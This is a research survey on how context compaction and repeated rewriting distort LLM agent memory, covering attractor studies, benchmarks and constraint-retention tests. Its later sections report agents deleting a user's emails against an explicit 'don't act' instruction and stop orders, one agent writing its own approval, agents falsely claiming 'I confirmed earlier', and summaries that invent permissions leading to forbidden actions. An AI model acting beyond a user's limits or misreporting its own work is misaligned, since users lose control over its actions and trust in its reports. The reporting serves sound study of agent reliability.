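All ten texts dealt with sweeteners and weight, so 4.4 may not be the model's general default for certainty. The evidence on that subject is mixed, and the model may have learned this. A chain of rewrites about the boiling point of water might settle at a much higher score. The model would still be causing the shift, but through what it has learned about the subject rather than through a habitual tone.

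Study 3 followed a balanced text on how organizations should handle personal data. The text set out three viewpoints, with phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes", and acknowledged that every approach has trade-offs. By step 100, the texts retained fewer than one of the three viewpoints on average, and only 59% still mentioned trade-offs. Words such as "framework" and "pillars" had become much more common, and the disagreement between people had often become a list of considerations. If the same happened in an agent's memory, a note that finance wants one refund rule and support wants another could become a note about "balancing two priorities", with no record of who wanted what.

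In many chains the text turned into an analytical framework, but in many others it did not. A model rated each text from 1 (viewpoints that people hold) to 5 (an analytical framework), and the mean rose from 1.33 to 3.29. The final standard deviation was 1.88, close to the maximum possible for that mean, so most texts must have scored near 1 or near 5. Framework language was still increasing at step 100, long after the loss of viewpoints had leveled off.

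### How the instruction changes the pull

How strongly a text is pulled toward the model's defaults depends on what the model is told to do with it. In the earlier *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues ran 50-step chains with six models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They started from 20 human-written texts and used three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

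For each property they measured, such as length or reading difficulty, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final = I + s × initial

The slope s is the fraction of an initial difference that remains at the end. Perez and colleagues place the attractor at I/(1 − s), where I is the line's intercept. This is the value that the line maps to itself. They define the attractor's strength as 1 − s. Ten passes of the hasty-or-cautious chain would give a slope of 0.056, an attractor at 20% and a strength of 0.94. Unlike Griffiths and Kalish, they don't have to assume that a model has a prior.

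Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. A further test that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed confirmed the pattern. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties. Models also changed texts in different directions, with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 shortening them on average and GPT-4o-mini lengthening them. Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every condition, but their method counts any slope between −1 and 1 as one, so an attractor's strength is more informative than its presence.

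Compaction prompts fall somewhere between these instructions. Anthropic's request for "anything that would be helpful" lets the model decide what matters, so it should move summaries toward the model's own defaults more strongly than a prompt that lists exactly what to keep. None of these experiments tested this directly.

Whether repeated rewriting settles can depend on the instruction. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found that repeated paraphrasing converged, while repeatedly asking the same model to negate a text kept the text changing with no stable pattern.

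An attractor can also be a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The versions began to alternate, each resembling the one two steps earlier. For instance, GPT-4o-mini alternated between calling the US Senate filibuster a "safeguard" against the majority "dominating" the minority and a "protection" against the majority "overpowering" the minority. The alternation continued when Wang and colleagues switched among four models or four prompts. At least some of these defaults therefore seem common to many models, so changing the compactor might not remove them.

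### Stable texts, faithful and useless

Repeated rewriting may stop changing a text while nearly all of its original content remains. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each, with instructions to improve the writing and preserve every claim and number. With randomness in the model's word choice minimized, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. The first revision altered about 6% of the text, and later ones much less.

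Each of the 50 abstracts settled on its own polished form, so the default here was a style rather than a single shared text. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten abstracts, rated all ten as having kept their meaning, and picked the final version every time. A model may well be biased toward prose that another model has polished, but the edits were small, which also suggests that little content was lost. A compactor has a harder task because it must shorten the text and can't keep every claim.

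The translation chains in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* had the opposite outcome. Two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters translated short English documents into another language and back, 100 times. In one document, a court fined a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was about a bus that was fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for being hit by a rock, and it included an explosion.

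Chains through French, which is closer to English and better represented in the models' training, lost far less. When the chain ran through both French and Thai and switched between the two models, only 6% of the statements still agreed with the original by round 10, and 4% by round 100. Accuracy leveled off because it was already near zero. It would have done so even if the text had kept getting worse, so the leveling isn't evidence of an attractor.

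When the models only rephrased the documents in English, accuracy fell more steadily, with no clear leveling off by round 100. Randomness seems to cause much of the continuing loss. With randomness near zero, one model lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds of translation through French and then stayed level. More restrictive prompts also reduced the distortion.

Stability alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether an agent's memory has kept its original content or drifted to a default. In the hasty-or-cautious chain, each pass loses information about the first note, as the data processing inequality allows. The text approaches a default as this information is lost, and the shares settle when almost none remains. GPT-5.5's abstracts, by contrast, stopped changing with their content nearly intact. Someone who compared only the last two versions could not tell these cases apart.

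### Memories that keep taking in new material

None of these prose chains took in anything from outside after the first step. A working agent adds new episodes before each pass, so Griffiths and Kalish's result no longer applies in its simple form. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, showed that if what learners observe can favor some languages over others, the languages the chain ends at reflect both the learners' biases and the world's structure.

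They tested this with chains of 20 people who learned made-up words for 36 squares and passed them on. The words came to separate small squares from large ones when the squares fell into two clear size groups, and dark from light when they fell into dark and light groups. There were only two chains in each condition, but all four went the predicted way.

The same can happen to the agent's note. Suppose the agent is hasty, and each week's events raise the chance that a pass turns "cautious" into "hasty" from 0.05 to 0.15. The long-run share of "hasty" rises from 20% to 43%. The note is still wrong more than half the time, but the share now depends partly on how the agent behaves.

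Real memories that take in new material keep changing. Liu's chains kept learning from each new life, and after eight lives they had reached the level that the single agent reached after about four. In the puzzle notes that Zhang, Lin and colleagues tracked, one instruction kept replacing another as new puzzles arrived. Using a memory can also keep it from becoming empty. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites work by Kirby and colleagues (2015) in which chains that only passed a language on produced degenerate languages, while chains that also had to communicate with it kept it expressive. Similarly, an agent that acts on a bad note may see the consequences and correct the note.

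New material does not protect the old, though. In the example with weekly events, each pass keeps 65% of the first note's influence instead of 75%, so about 1% remains after ten passes. This may be an advantage for a description of the agent's habits, since recent behavior is better evidence than an old note, but it is a serious problem for an instruction that the user gave only once.

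## The view that compression is necessary and mostly harmless

The third view is that an agent has to compress its history to work at all, and that a good summary mostly leaves out what the agent no longer needs. Engineers who build agents usually judge a summary by whether the agent can finish its job with it. By that standard, many losses are harmless. The customer-support agent in Navid's tutorial, for example, completed every ticket even though its summary left out details.

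### The practical case

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 guide for developers, predicts that agents will need compaction even as context windows grow. Models recall details less accurately from longer contexts, an effect called context rot. Anthropic attributes context rot to models' architecture and training. A model relates every token to every other, so n tokens have n² relationships, which spread its attention more thinly as n grows. Models also train on more short texts than long ones. Accuracy declines gradually as the context grows, so an agent may work better from a summary even when its full history would still fit.

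*Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports such a gain. A model with 1.2 billion parameters recalled more from compacted versions of recorded sessions than from their full histories. In long sessions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compaction raised the share of problems solved by 12 percentage points without using more tokens. The gain depended on a context window that was small for the amount of reasoning, a threshold that triggered compaction early enough, and sessions long enough to need it.

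Long contexts also cost more. Tirmazi and colleagues quote a price of $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5. At that price, sending an 800,000-token history costs $8 at every step, while sending a 100,000-token summary costs $1. Caching can lower both figures, but a long task may take hundreds of steps.

Developers can also train models to summarize well. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe how Cursor makes summarizing part of the reinforcement learning for its coding model, Composer, so that the model can learn from tasks much longer than its context window. This training should favor summaries that help finish the training tasks, but they may leave out other information.

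Anthropic says compaction lets an agent continue "with minimal performance degradation", but warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details that only later prove important. It advises developers to tune their prompts to capture everything relevant before trimming. Tirmazi and colleagues report that Codex displays a warning after compaction that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

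### Budget, harm and the best trade-off

Rate–distortion theory, a branch of information theory, makes this view precise. *What to Keep, What to Forget* applies it to agent memory. The theory needs a memory budget, such as 3,000 tokens, and a measure of harm, such as the share of later requests that the agent gets wrong because something is missing. Every compactor that stays within the budget has some average harm, and the best compactor is the one with the lowest. If H is the history, Q a later request and C(H) the summary, the least achievable harm for a budget B is

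D(B) = min E[harm(C(H), Q)], with the size of C(H) at most B

where E is the average over histories and requests, and the minimum is over all compactors. A larger budget can only lower D(B) or leave it unchanged. Plotting D(B) against B gives the best achievable trade-off between size and harm.

How far an agent can compress its history depends on what people will ask about it later. One bit is enough if the only question is whether a migration is finished, but a summary of 2,000 unrelated measurements has to keep nearly all of them if someone may ask for any one.

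A compactor needs extra space when it must choose what to keep before the request arrives. Suppose a history contains 16 independent settings, each with four equally likely values. If the compactor knew which setting the agent would need, it could store just that one in two bits. Otherwise it needs 32 bits to be sure of having the answer. *What to Keep, What to Forget* equates the extra space with the number of bits that specify the request, which would be only four here, but the actual difference is 30 bits.

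*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) measures harm by how much worse the agent's decisions become. It proves that, for a given request, two histories can safely share one memory exactly when a single action is good enough in both. In Chai and colleagues' example, the memory "the user set a retry limit" doesn't record whether the limit was five or seven. The missing number does no harm if the next request is to rename a file, because the agent does the same thing either way, but it matters if the request is to write the retry code.

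But in the proof, the memory system sees the request before it selects what the agent will read. A compactor runs before the request arrives, so it can safely merge the two histories only if the condition holds for every request that might follow.

### A good summary that fails on a rare request

Suppose the billing agent's summary has room for three of four details, and each later request depends on exactly one of the four. The last two columns give the average harm per request from leaving a detail out.

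| Detail | Requests that need it | Harm if every failure costs 1 | Harm if wrongly emailing customers costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file being edited | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The command that runs the tests | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The payment provider's software version | 14% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| The instruction not to email customers | 1% | 0.01 | 1.00 |

If every failure counts the same, the best summary leaves out the instruction about emails. The agent then handles 99% of requests correctly but fails every time that instruction matters. Over 100 independent requests, the chance that it matters at least once is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If wrongly emailing customers is 100 times as bad as any other failure, the best summary leaves out the software version instead. A benchmark that counts every failure equally would still score the first summary higher.

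Tirmazi and colleagues make the same distinction formally. A compactor can have a low average error over the expected requests but a high error on a rare one. Keeping the error low for every possible request takes at least as much space as keeping the average low.

Their analysis covers a single compaction, which they describe as the most favorable case for the agent. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) points out that *What to Keep, What to Forget* also analyzes only one compaction and treats the buildup of errors over several compactions as a hypothesis. The theory shows that a single compaction can be harmless, but doesn't establish whether 20 in a row would be.

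### Ten days of conversation

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) shows that an agent can rewrite its memory for ten simulated days and still remember most of what it needs. Zou designed the study to test the idea that dreams distort the day's experience so that the brain does not learn it too literally. Zou corrupted the transcripts from which an agent wrote its memory, but found no improvement in its performance on new tasks. The study also included an agent that worked from clean transcripts and one that did no rewriting.

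The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, received 130,000 tokens of conversation a day. Each night it read the day's transcript and its current memory, a list of short items, then added, updated or merged items. The memory could hold 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth. Zou repeated the experiment with three conversation histories, each with 84 answerable questions. After the last night, the agent answered 76% correctly with clean rewriting and 14% without rewriting. On the 22 questions per history that needed facts from more than one session, it scored 71% with clean rewriting and 0% without rewriting.

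Without rewriting, the memory kept only the most recent turns that fit within the limit. At the end it held only part of the tenth day and nothing from the first nine, and the agent had no archive to search. The agent could see only about 9% of the 1.3 million tokens, so a score of 14% is unsurprising. The comparison is good evidence against keeping only recent text, but not against keeping raw records that the agent can search. It doesn't conflict with the finding by Zhang, Lin and colleagues that raw records outperformed rewritten lessons, because their method kept the old records.

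The 76% is impressive for a memory about one-eleventh the size of the conversations. Recall also did not trend downward as facts aged, ranging from 59% to 89% for facts one to ten nights old. If every rewrite lost a fixed share of the memory, the first day's facts would have been recalled worst. But the agent's nightly edits left an item unchanged unless the model revised it, and the size limit rose every night. Ordinary compaction, by contrast, rewrites the whole summary, which hardly grows.

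The agent could also apply facts that users had mentioned in conversation but never stated as instructions, such as one user only ever having about 15 minutes at a time. With clean rewriting, it acted on 53% of these facts in unfamiliar kinds of tasks, compared with 8% without rewriting.

When Zou corrupted 40% of the transcript turns with plausible but wrong details, the agent stored those details as facts and recall fell to 60%. On questions whose right answer still appeared in another turn, the agent was correct only 40% of the time, compared with 75% under clean rewriting. Passages from *Moby-Dick* had no consistent effect on recall, apparently because the model identified them as out of place and omitted them. Mistakes in an agent's own earlier summaries would usually be plausible ones.

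### Benchmarks that hardly notice compaction

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of compaction on long tasks from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model. Salle and colleagues ran a few tasks from each in OpenCode, with compaction thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

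GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, yet its scores on PaperBench and ProgramBench barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was just as stable, compacting about five times per run at the lowest threshold and less than once at the highest. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold, where it compacted about 28 times per run, and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly flat. PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion for any model, and a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely compacted.

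Salle and colleagues also compared five compaction methods at the lowest threshold:

- The model summarizes its own work, which is the default.
- The harness also clears old tool outputs as the agent works.
- The harness saves the full context to a file before the model summarizes it.
- The harness removes the model's earlier reasoning before the summary.
- A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary.

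No method clearly beat the default. On PaperBench, Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well with all of them, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when the harness removed its reasoning or when Haiku wrote the summary. Haiku's summaries also lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to 0.18.

Saving the full context brought no improvement, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped to about 0.24 on PaperBench. Access to the full context should make compaction lossless, because the agent can look up anything the summary omits. For the two stronger models, either the summaries had lost little that the tasks required or the agents didn't look up what was missing.

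Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the design of the benchmarks. The goal is fixed, no user interrupts, and the agent's progress stays on disk in files it can reread. In real coding sessions, by contrast, summaries dropped instructions on how to work about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

The experiment could have missed small effects. Each setting had only two runs per task, and the scores exclude runs without a valid submission. The scores also don't reflect whether the agent followed the rules. When Salle and colleagues gave a score of zero to runs that broke a rule on ProgramBench or PostTrainBench, runs with no compactions scored 0.03 below the task average, and runs with 32 or more scored 0.28 below. Without this penalty, scores stayed within 0.07 of the average. Compaction may not have caused the difference, since runs with more compactions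 also tend to be longer, and there were few violations.

### From benchmark scores to real use

If files on disk explain the stable scores, compaction should do more harm when an agent's progress exists only in its context. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run and had another model compress the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then continued from the summary and could take no more actions than the original run had left.

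Averaged over twelve compactors, the agent completed only 56.7% of the tasks. With the best one, Claude Opus 5, it completed 68.5%. The type of task made a large difference:

| Progress when compaction happened | Web searches completed | Coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% |

A search agent accumulates evidence in its context, while a coding agent's work is saved in its files. Chen, Chen and colleagues checked this explanation by giving the coding agent neither the history nor a summary. It completed 71.9% of the tasks when it started from the files saved three-quarters of the way through, compared with 15.6% when it started from the original files. At the one-quarter point, adding the summary didn't help, as the agent completed 64.0% of the tasks with it and 66.7% without it.

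These tests are harsher than ordinary compaction in some ways. The coding histories averaged under 9,000 tokens, so a summary written early in a run had only about 230 tokens. An agent that finishes slightly past the action limit also counts as a failure. But ordinary compaction can be more severe on very long histories, since the summaries Cim and colleagues measured shrank to 3% of the original.

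Among the runs that failed before using up their actions, 57% had a summary that presented a tentative conclusion as settled. The agent was also more likely to repeat work it had already done when a summary left out something critical.

All these benchmark tasks have a fixed goal, so the compactor can roughly predict what the agent will need. A real user can ask for something new. Suppose the billing agent tries a fast calculation library on Tuesday, finds that it rounds some refunds incorrectly, and removes it. A summary written to help finish the migration can safely omit this. If it does, and the user asks for faster code on Friday, the same library will look like the obvious choice, because the files don't show why the agent rejected it either.

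Some requests depend on almost everything in the input. Salle and colleagues cite a compacting agent built on GPT-5 that scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark, but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where an answer depends on nearly every line. A user could make both kinds of request in one session.

Zou's experiment is closer to real use in one respect, because the agent wrote its memory without knowing the questions. It still missed about a quarter of them, even though they were about users' personal details, which a personal assistant has good reason to remember. Those details are easier to recognize as important than the reason for rejecting a library on Tuesday.

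## Do a user's limits and qualifications survive compaction?

A summary can keep everything an agent needs to finish a job but omit the user's limits and qualifications. The agent may then do something the user has forbidden, even if its benchmark scores stay the same.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants. According to Fortune (2026), the same workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent started deleting emails. She told it to stop three times within a few minutes, but it continued, and she ran to the computer that hosted it. Fortune reports that she lost the entire inbox, while The Daily Star's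 *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* mentions hundreds of emails.

In a post quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". This is her own diagnosis, and she was not sure of all of it. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but in a follow-up quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wondered whether she had missed one. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new orders to stop.

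### The same request in 100 sessions

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar cleanup. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 messages and asked it to suggest deletions, but added "don't act until I tell you to". The deletion tool needed no separate approval, so only this instruction prevented the agent from deleting messages. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's prompt. The researchers produced 20 summaries this way and resumed the task five times from each, with a message such as "Keep going", for 100 sessions in total.

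The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had dropped the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it (8%). These percentages are rough, because five sessions share each summary and only five of the 20 summaries kept the constraint. OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences, yet 15 of the 20 summaries left this constraint out.

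When the user's first message after compaction repeated the constraint, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one, it wrote something like an approval itself, then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. Some summaries may also have misstated the task. In an example that Wang and colleagues show in full, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, an error that repeating the constraint does not correct.

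### How CONPACT tests side constraints

To measure such losses more broadly, Wang and colleagues built a test suite called CONPACT. It has 15 side constraints, three of each kind:

| Kind | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft messages, but let me send them |
| Information | What it may reveal, read or record | Don't write my phone number into any file |
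| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several good options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of its replies | Reply only in bullet points |

Each test inserts one constraint into a long history and has a compactor shorten the history. The constraint can appear in the user's first message, one halfway through, the last one, or several. It may also come with added wording to mark it as important or as applying for the rest of the session. The histories come from chats, tool use and web research.

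Retention is the share of compacted texts that still state the constraint. GPT-5.4 judges this, and it agreed with a human annotator on all 50 texts that the human checked. To measure compliance, a model reads the compacted text and a new request, then picks one of two responses, only one of which respects the constraint. A model that has never seen the constraint gets about half of these right, so Wang and colleagues also calculate effective retention:

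(A − N) / (B − N)

Here A is compliance after compaction, N is compliance when the history never contained the constraint, and B is compliance when the constraint comes right after the summary. For the best compactor using an open model on tool-use histories, (A − N) / (B − N) is (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28%.

### What the compactors kept

Average retention was 17%, but the compactors and histories differed so much that the average describes few of them. This table shows some of the results, with the constraint in the user's first message:

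| Compactor | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% includes two simple methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. The four combinations of an open model and a prompt averaged 9%. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%, even though its histories were longer (220,000 tokens instead of 100,000).

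With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in web research but 6.7% in chat. Each 100,000-token chat history joins about 128 separate conversations, and the longer histories used for GPT-5.4-mini were built the same way. A compactor could easily assume that a rule from the first conversation no longer applied by the last, even though these constraints began with "For the rest of this session".

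Constraints near the start of a history were lost most often. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of those in the first message of a tool-use history, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message. Limits that a user sets at the beginning of a long job are therefore the most likely to be lost. When the history was half as long, retention rose to 59% for the first message but stayed about the same for the last. At 10,000 tokens, the better compactors kept around 90%. Calling a constraint important raised retention from 24% to 38%. Repeating it also helped, though most of the benefit came from the first ten repetitions. Keeping constraints in a separate list outside the summary preserved over 90% of them.

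Compaction didn't cause all the disobedience. Even with the entire tool-use history in view, including the constraint, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant response only 65% of the time. After compaction with OpenClaw's prompt, the rate was still 61%, although nearly two-thirds of the constraints were gone. Two smaller models did better with summaries than with full histories. A constraint 100,000 tokens back already has much less influence on a model, so losing it in compaction reduces compliance less than the retention figures suggest.

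Prohibitions seem especially likely to fade this way. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models formatting rules early in a debugging conversation and later added 20 tool descriptions to the context, without any compaction. When asked for an incident report, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% of the time at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Two of the three other models with detailed results showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed nearly every rule throughout.

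### Constraints from real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions with at least one compaction from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between users and coding agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied at compaction. A model then judged whether an agent could learn each constraint from the next summary. By this measure, 81% survived, or 75.5% according to a second judge model from a different developer.

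How often a user's instructions survived depended on their type. The summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, such as a request for a warning under certain conditions. They dropped 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. A feature leaves traces in the code and in the agent's account of its progress, but leaving a file alone does not. The same may be true of Gamage's rules: a model can copy the incident number from its own earlier replies, but avoiding bullet points leaves nothing to copy.

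Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. The agent violated seven of the 24 that did (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%), a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was wider for process instructions, where the agent violated four of seven dropped instructions and three of 19 kept ones, but these numbers are tiny. The 19% also shows that an agent often breaks constraints its summary still contains.

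### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the constraints explain some of the gap between 17% and 81%. Over a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which are part of the task itself, while CONPACT's constraints are unrelated to the history around them. But even the process instructions and scope exclusions in SWE-chat survived more than 60% of the time.

The joined-up conversations in CONPACT also account for some of it, especially in chat. But Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people wrote in real GitHub issues, using the unbroken coding sessions that followed, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them. Many of these constraints were prohibitions because the researchers found them by searching for phrases such as "do not".

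The difference in compactors probably matters most. The open models in CONPACT reduced 100,000 tokens to between about 350 and 860, less than 1% of the original. The SWE-chat summaries came from Claude Code, which instructs the model to include the user's requests and intent. GPT-5.4-mini did well in two of CONPACT's three settings once its prompt had a heading for constraints. The 81% figure is the better guide for someone using a current coding agent, while 17% is closer to what to expect from a small model that compresses very heavily.

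Both figures describe a single compaction. Salle and colleagues studied repeated compaction by counting how many of ProgramBench's three anti-cheating rules, such as the ban on using the internet, each summary omitted. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, even though the prompt had asked for constraints that should persist. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, since GPT-5.3-Codex compacted far more often than Claude Opus 4.6 and omitted 2.7 rules per summary, compared with 0.5 for Opus.

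### Rules the model wouldn't follow anyway

Losing a constraint matters less if the agent would have followed it anyway. In the GitHub sessions, a compactor that deleted individual words kept less than 1% of the constraints, but a model reading its output still chose the compliant response 80% of the time. Many of these constraints were probably ordinary good practice or obvious from the work so far.

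Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether models still follow rules after compaction. Some were arbitrary company rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company or keeping purchases under a $100 cap. Others were norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. Each session stated a rule, continued with unrelated work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke a rule while the full history was in view. After one compaction, they broke rules in 30% of sessions. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for company rules but only six for the norms.

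Omitting rules from the summaries clearly caused the violations here. When Chen removed a rule from a summary by hand, GLM-5.1 broke it 60% of the time, and when Chen put it back, the rate returned to zero. Which model wrote the summary also mattered more than which model read it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of sessions after its own summaries and 53% after summaries by a DeepSeek model. The models never broke rules in the system prompt, which the harness did not compact.

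The effect is much stronger than in SWE-chat, perhaps because Chen always ends with a direct request for the forbidden action. A real user may never ask for it, and one who does may have changed their mind about the rule.

### Open questions that turn into findings

Agents also qualify their own claims by marking them as uncertain or untested. Compactors may drop these qualifications as quickly as Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains lost their hedges. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) shows what can follow in a coding session with Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. The user wanted to copy text from a terminal without stray line breaks. The agent had chosen a way to intercept the copying, but compaction happened before it built anything.

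Woolford and Suzuki replayed the session many times from that moment. Without compaction, the agent pursued its plan in all 15 runs. After the harness's default summary, it did so in only 13 of 35. Every summary had turned the open investigation into a finding that an extension could not intercept the copying.

Agents then mistook this verdict for their own work. One wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed. In 12 runs, the agents did check some other claim in the summary, usually one that a quick test could settle, so they weren't simply credulous. The compactor also couldn't see the agent's private reasoning, where the agent had stated its decision, because the harness hid it. This is one case with one small model, but many of the failed runs in CompAct-Bench had summaries with the same fault.

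### Permissions that nobody gave

A summary can also add a permission or restriction. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for such additions in summaries by two small open models, using tasks with a complete record of what the agent was allowed to do. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries contained an unsupported restriction, and between 0.1% and 1.3% an unsupported permission. These are minimums, because the readers checked only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. In one case, a colleague had approved renaming something and withdrawn the approval two steps later, but the summary still described the renaming as conditionally approved.

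Chu took sessions with false permissions, replaced the sentences stating those permissions with neutral filler, and replayed the sessions. Unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu had not planned the first comparison in advance. Replacing false restrictions made no clear difference in the main planned test. Agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the restriction and 119 without it.

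Consolidation can create permissions even when it invents no facts. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse, in which the memory keeps a claim but loses the limits that its source placed on its use. For example, an agent may update a user's profile if the user says they live in Seattle, but it should ask first if the information comes from a third party's report. If both are stored as "The user lives in Seattle", the agent can't tell whether it needs to ask.

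Zhan and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of histories. In each pair, the same claim came from the user in one history and, in the other, from a source that couldn't authorize the later action, such as a web page or the agent's own suggestion. They tested seven models with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unauthorized claim gained authority. The remaining combination avoided this only because it left out all 350 unauthorized claims.

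One such error in 350 is enough to count, so the average rates are more informative. The models omitted 74.0% of the unauthorized claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and recorded 17.8% with more authority than their source allowed. The claims that entered memory therefore lost their limits about two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of such errors, at 5.2%, largely because it kept so few of the claims.

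Agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases when a memory had no source, and still did so in 40.5% when the text named the source. In a full test, Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the memories and acted on them. It took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases, and in none when each memory was labeled with its authority.

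## Is emotional and striking content amplified or muted?

Compactors lose some kinds of instruction more often than others, and they may also preserve emotional content unevenly. An agent's history can contain an angry complaint from a user, a near disaster with the production database and hundreds of routine steps. The agent could remember mostly problems if the dramatic parts outlast the rest, but if the compactor tones them down, a serious warning could look like a minor remark.

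Researchers have found evidence of both amplification and muting. In experiments with an early version of ChatGPT, negative and threatening details outlasted others, while a newer Google model removed strong emotion from texts it passed along a chain. The two teams measured different things, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

### Survival, share and intensity

A detail survives if it is still in the text after summarization. Its share is the fraction of the text it takes up, and its intensity is how strongly it is worded. Share can rise while intensity falls, because share also depends on how much of the other text is cut.

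Say the billing agent's notes on a meeting contain ten remarks, all of the same length. One is a grievance from a manager who is furious that the new system charged some customers twice. The grievance survives every pass, while each of the other nine remarks has a 50% chance of surviving each pass. If p is the chance that an ordinary remark is still there, the grievance's expected share of the notes is

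(1 − (1 − p)¹⁰) / (10p)

where p is 0.5ⁿ after n passes. Now let the wording of the grievance cool by one point per pass on a seven-point scale of intensity, while the ordinary remarks stay at 1.

| Passes | Ordinary remarks left, on average | Grievance's expected share | Grievance's intensity | Average intensity of the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10% | 6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 20% | 5 | 1.8 |
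| 2 | 2.3 | 38% | 4 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 59% | 3 | 2.2 |

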